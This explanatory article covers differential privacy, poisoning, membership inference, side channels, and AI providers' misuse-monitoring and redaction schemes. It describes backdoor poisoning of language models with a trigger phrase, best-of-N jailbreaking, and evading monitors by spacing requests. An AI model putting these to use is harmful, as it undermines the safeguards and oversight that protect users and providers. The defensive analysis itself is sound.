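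The defender runs the network many times on one image and averages the score, from 0 to 1, that it gives each class. Let p_A be the highest average and p_B the runner-up. An alteration can at worst divide p_A by e^ε and multiply p_B by e^ε, with small corrections for δ. The top class therefore stays on top whenever

p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ

Suppose p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and δ is negligible. At ε = 1, the worst alteration lowers p_A to about 0.33 and raises p_B to about 0.27, so the model's answer does not change. At ε = 1.2, an alteration could raise p_B above p_A, so the defender cannot certify the image.

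Here ε grows with the size of the alteration and shrinks as the defender adds noise. For bell-curve noise with standard deviation 0.5, the standard DP formula certifies these averages against changes of up to about 0.2. The later bound by Cohen and colleagues certifies them up to 0.64, because it uses the exact shape of the bell curve instead of summarising it by ε and δ. Neither certificate protects anyone's data, because the noise hides only small changes to the input image and the network may still have memorised its training set.

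### Poisoned training data

Ordinary DP training also restricts a poisoner, because it limits the influence of every record, including a poisoned document. Yuzhe Ma, Xiaojin Zhu and Justin Hsu proved limits of this kind in 2019 and showed that they weaken as the attacker adds records. Suppose a clinic trains a model with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and the model would have a 0.1 per cent chance of acquiring some harmful behaviour without poisoning. The inequality that limits membership inference then also limits the chance of that behaviour under poisoning, with "the model behaves harmfully" in place of "the attacker says yes". By group privacy, μ grows in proportion to the number of poisoned records.

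| Poisoned records | Highest possible chance of the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 250 | 100% |

The last row matters because of an experiment that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. To limit the influence of 250 documents as tightly as the clinic limits the influence of one, a developer would have to make μ 250 times smaller, which would add so much noise that the model would lose most of what it could learn from the clean documents.

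So the proof gives no protection against this attack, though private training might still hinder it in practice. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models learn rare facts poorly, and a model also has to learn a backdoor from few examples. But an attacker can design the poisoned documents to push the model consistently in one direction, so a developer would need to test private training against an attacker who knows about the clipping and noise.

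Checks on training data help privacy in return. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Florian Tramèr and others showed that an attacker who poisons less than 0.1 per cent of a training set can make inference attacks on other people's records 10 to 100 times more successful. A check that removes the poisoned data prevents this extra leak. If the check fails, DP still limits the leak, because its guarantee for each record holds whatever the other records contain.

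### Robust models that remember more

Developers usually harden an image classifier with adversarial training. At each step, they search for the small change to each training image that most misleads the model, then train the model to classify the altered image correctly.

In 2019, Liwei Song, Reza Shokri and Prateek Mittal found that adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Their attack on a classifier of small colour photographs was right about 57 per cent of the time after ordinary training and about 75 per cent after adversarial training, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Across the defences they tested, the gap between the attack's true and false positive rates grew by up to 4.5 times. This is probably because the model has to give the same answer when a training image is slightly altered, which gives each image more influence over the model. The models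 also classified altered training images far more accurately than altered new ones, a difference an attacker can measure. In the same year, Felipe Mejia and colleagues found that robust models were also more vulnerable to model inversion.

Later work suggests that robustness need not reduce privacy. In 2022 Zhiqi Bu and Yuan Zhang reported a classifier trained at ε = 2 that correctly labelled 90 per cent of ordinary test images and 72 per cent of images altered by up to 0.5. Its non-private counterpart did 9 points worse on the altered images. Bu and Zhang started from a model pretrained on public images, which the ε does not cover. They also did not use adversarial training, and a developer who wants the stronger robustness it provides still has to measure how much the model leaks about its training data. Song and colleagues' averages are a poor substitute, because the most exposed records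 can be far worse off than the average, as Aerni and colleagues showed.

### Filters that leak

A filter can reveal the data it uses. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) describes cases of this, including one that defeats the differential privacy guarantee.

Deduplication software that removes whole clusters of near-identical texts can weaken the privacy guarantee of DP-SGD. Suppose an attacker can contribute documents and wants to know whether a certain patient's letter is in a hospital's collection. The attacker writes 100 texts that each resemble the letter but do not closely resemble one another. If the letter is in the collection, it links the texts into one cluster, which the software removes; otherwise, the texts stay. Anyone who obtains the finished model can then infer whether the letter was there by testing whether the model learned the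 attacker's texts. DP-SGD limits the effect of one record, but here one letter determines whether 100 others are used in training, so the effective ε is up to 100 times larger than the published value.

This problem comes from checks that compare records, not from those that judge each record by itself. If the hospital rejects letters that are too long or contain forbidden characters, removing one patient's letter does not affect the others, so the DP guarantee still holds. A similar leak occurs after training if an output filter blocks any answer that matches the training text. An attacker can get the model to repeat a guess and learn from the block that the guess was in the data, even if the model never memorised it. The DP guarantee does not cover such a filter, because the filter uses the raw data again.

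### Misuse spread over many requests

A filter that judges one request at a time does not need to store anything, but some attacks look harmless one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1 per cent chance, 300 of them will succeed at least once 95 per cent of the time. A log would show 300 near-copies, but a provider that deletes each prompt immediately has no log to inspect. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another.

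For this reason Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026 it kept prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to their successors, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. By default no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a member of a small approved group may open it, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless they have been flagged or the law requires it to keep them. Cloud companies that resell the models had to enforce the rule too. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's service blocked requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from customers who had not agreed to share data with the provider.

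Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that business customers would dislike the policy and that the company might lose business as a result. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that safety monitoring is now closely tied to possible government access. Stored conversations can also end up in court. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. Many banks and hospitals also have rules about who may see privileged or medical material, and those rules exclude reviewers at AI companies.

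Storing an exact fingerprint of each prompt instead of its text would reveal less, but the fingerprint would not match 300 slightly different versions of the prompt. Embeddings would match them, but researchers have reconstructed much of the original text from embeddings.

### Leaving the logs with the customer

Anthropic announced a compromise on 1 September and opened it as a public beta on 23 November. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the 30-day requirement remains. "Zero data retention" therefore now means that the provider keeps nothing, although a month of prompts still exists.

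The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data in 15-minute sessions. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* reports that a case lists details such as the category of harm and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, and that the team reviews those transcripts and reports back. Anthropic receives an alert and some metadata but cannot open the conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) adds that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leave its environment.

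OpenAI previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) reports that the rollout began in September. The prompts and answers of a customer with zero data retention stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In both versions, automated systems examine related interactions together. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account.

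OpenAI makes one exception and keeps these customers' images for manual review if they are flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which American law requires it to report. The system does not cover people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts, whose data settings have not changed.

| Arrangement | Where the prompts stay | Who holds the keys | What the AI company's staff get after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
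| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud company | The provider, unless the customer adds its own | The flagged conversation, through approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud account | Customer | An alert and metadata |
| Private Safety Processing | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's storage | Customer | Category and severity |

### False alarms, appeals and verification

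A hospital's security team might well ask about a weakness in the hospital's software one day and about what its security tools can detect the next, which is the pattern Houze described as suspicious. OpenAI's staff, who see only a category and a severity, cannot tell the hospital's team from an attacker. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that the company had explained little about how it would handle false positives.

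OpenAI answers that customers can investigate an alert in their own records and may share relevant material if they want to appeal. The hospital could therefore lose some of the privacy it chose the system for if it appealed, though it could pick which conversations to disclose. Anthropic answers that customers' own staff are already cleared and trained to read the material. In its announcement, it accepts that human review helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. That work now falls to the customer, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that somebody has to staff the queue of alerts. A large bank can do this more easily than a clinic.

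Customer review works best against stolen credentials, because the customer is a victim and wants to know about the theft. It is weaker if the customer is the attacker, since a company set up to run a fraud can dismiss its own case. The provider then has to act on the alert alone, and may punish an innocent company or spare a guilty one.

An attacker could also try to evade the monitoring by spacing requests far apart. Anthropic says that its systems examine a "rolling window" of traffic but does not say how long the window is. It also has not argued that detection requires 30 days of storage. If it published the window's length, customers could judge whether that much storage is necessary, but attackers would also learn how long to wait.

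Verification may be the hardest problem. In an interview for CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible but difficult to check. The scanning software has to work on readable text, whoever holds the keys, so the customer must trust that it sends out only the narrow signal. Even that signal reveals a little. For example, an alert in the biological category from a drug company hints at what its researchers are asking about.

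Trusted hardware could let a customer check which scanning program is running. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues for this in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk whose abstract says that encryption and attestation can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because detectors have to change often to keep up with attackers, and every new version needs a new fingerprint and review. If the provider publishes the detector so that outsiders can review it, attackers can practise on a private copy, as they can with downloadable prompt filters. A provider could instead publish only the part that controls what leaves the machine and keep the detection rules secret. The customer would then know that only a category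 and a severity can get out, but not what triggers an alert.

On 25 November, OpenAI began testing a private inference service with a few business customers. The service runs the model itself in trusted hardware. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a companion to Private Safety Processing. Together they are meant to hide a prompt both while the model processes it and while the monitoring software examines it afterwards.

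### Removing personal details before sending

A customer can avoid part of this dispute by removing personal data from a prompt before sending it. Redaction is an input transformation, but it removes content that is harmful to the sender.

OpenAI released a model for this purpose, Privacy Filter, on 22 April 2026. Anyone can download it and run it on their own machine. It has 1.5 billion parameters, of which only 50 million are active. OpenAI began with a language model that predicts the next word and retrained it to label words instead:

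1. The model reads the whole text, up to 128,000 tokens, in one pass and can use the words on both sides of each token.
2. It estimates how likely each token is to begin, continue or end an item in one of eight categories, or to fall outside them all. The categories are names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords.
3. A search procedure picks the most likely sequence of labels that makes sense as a whole, so that an item cannot end before it begins.
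4. Software replaces each item with the name of its category.

Older tools look for fixed formats, such as phone numbers. Privacy Filter can also use context, for instance to keep a public figure's name but mask a private person's.

On a standard test collection, the model found 98.04 per cent of the personal items, and 94.04 per cent of what it masked was personal. After OpenAI corrected errors in the collection's labels, the second figure rose to 96.79 per cent and the first hardly changed. A clinic's letter may contain 20 personal items, and if the misses are independent, the model would miss at least one in about a third of such letters. It can also do much worse on unfamiliar text. In one test on a specialised field, its combined score was 54 per cent before further training on examples from that field and 96 per cent after. OpenAI warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers,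 that performance may vary between languages and naming customs, and that medical and legal uses still need human review.

Redaction can also remove what the main model needs. In OpenAI's example, an e-mail from Maya Chen to Jordan about a product launch loses the launch date, even though the date is hardly personal. Both names become the same label, so the model can't tell the sender from the recipient by name. A developer could number the labels and keep a table on the customer's machine to restore the names in the answer. Numbered labels would also help an agent that has to check whether an address belongs to the doctor or to an attacker.

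OpenAI says that Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool. None of its eight categories covers an illness, a job or an unusual event, and a combination of such details can identify a person. The filter protects only the kinds of detail listed beforehand, and an attacker can use the rest.

Researchers have tested how much anonymised text still reveals about people. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues had language models guess traits such as the home town and income of Reddit users from their comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time, and running the comments through an anonymisation tool first did not prevent such guesses. Also in 2023, Alex Nyffenegger and colleagues found that models could often identify the subject of a Wikipedia article after the researchers had masked the name. The models struggled with anonymised rulings from Switzerland's highest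 court, because training data contains little about most parties to a lawsuit.

Models that can search the web are not limited to what they learned in training. In January 2026 Tianshi Li examined interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. Using ordinary language models with web search, Li linked 6 of 24 interviews to particular scientific publications, and in some cases to one person. Scientists are easier to identify than most patients because their work is online. But if a patient is the only harbour pilot in a small town and collapsed during a marathon that the local paper covered, a letter with those details can identify them without giving a name.
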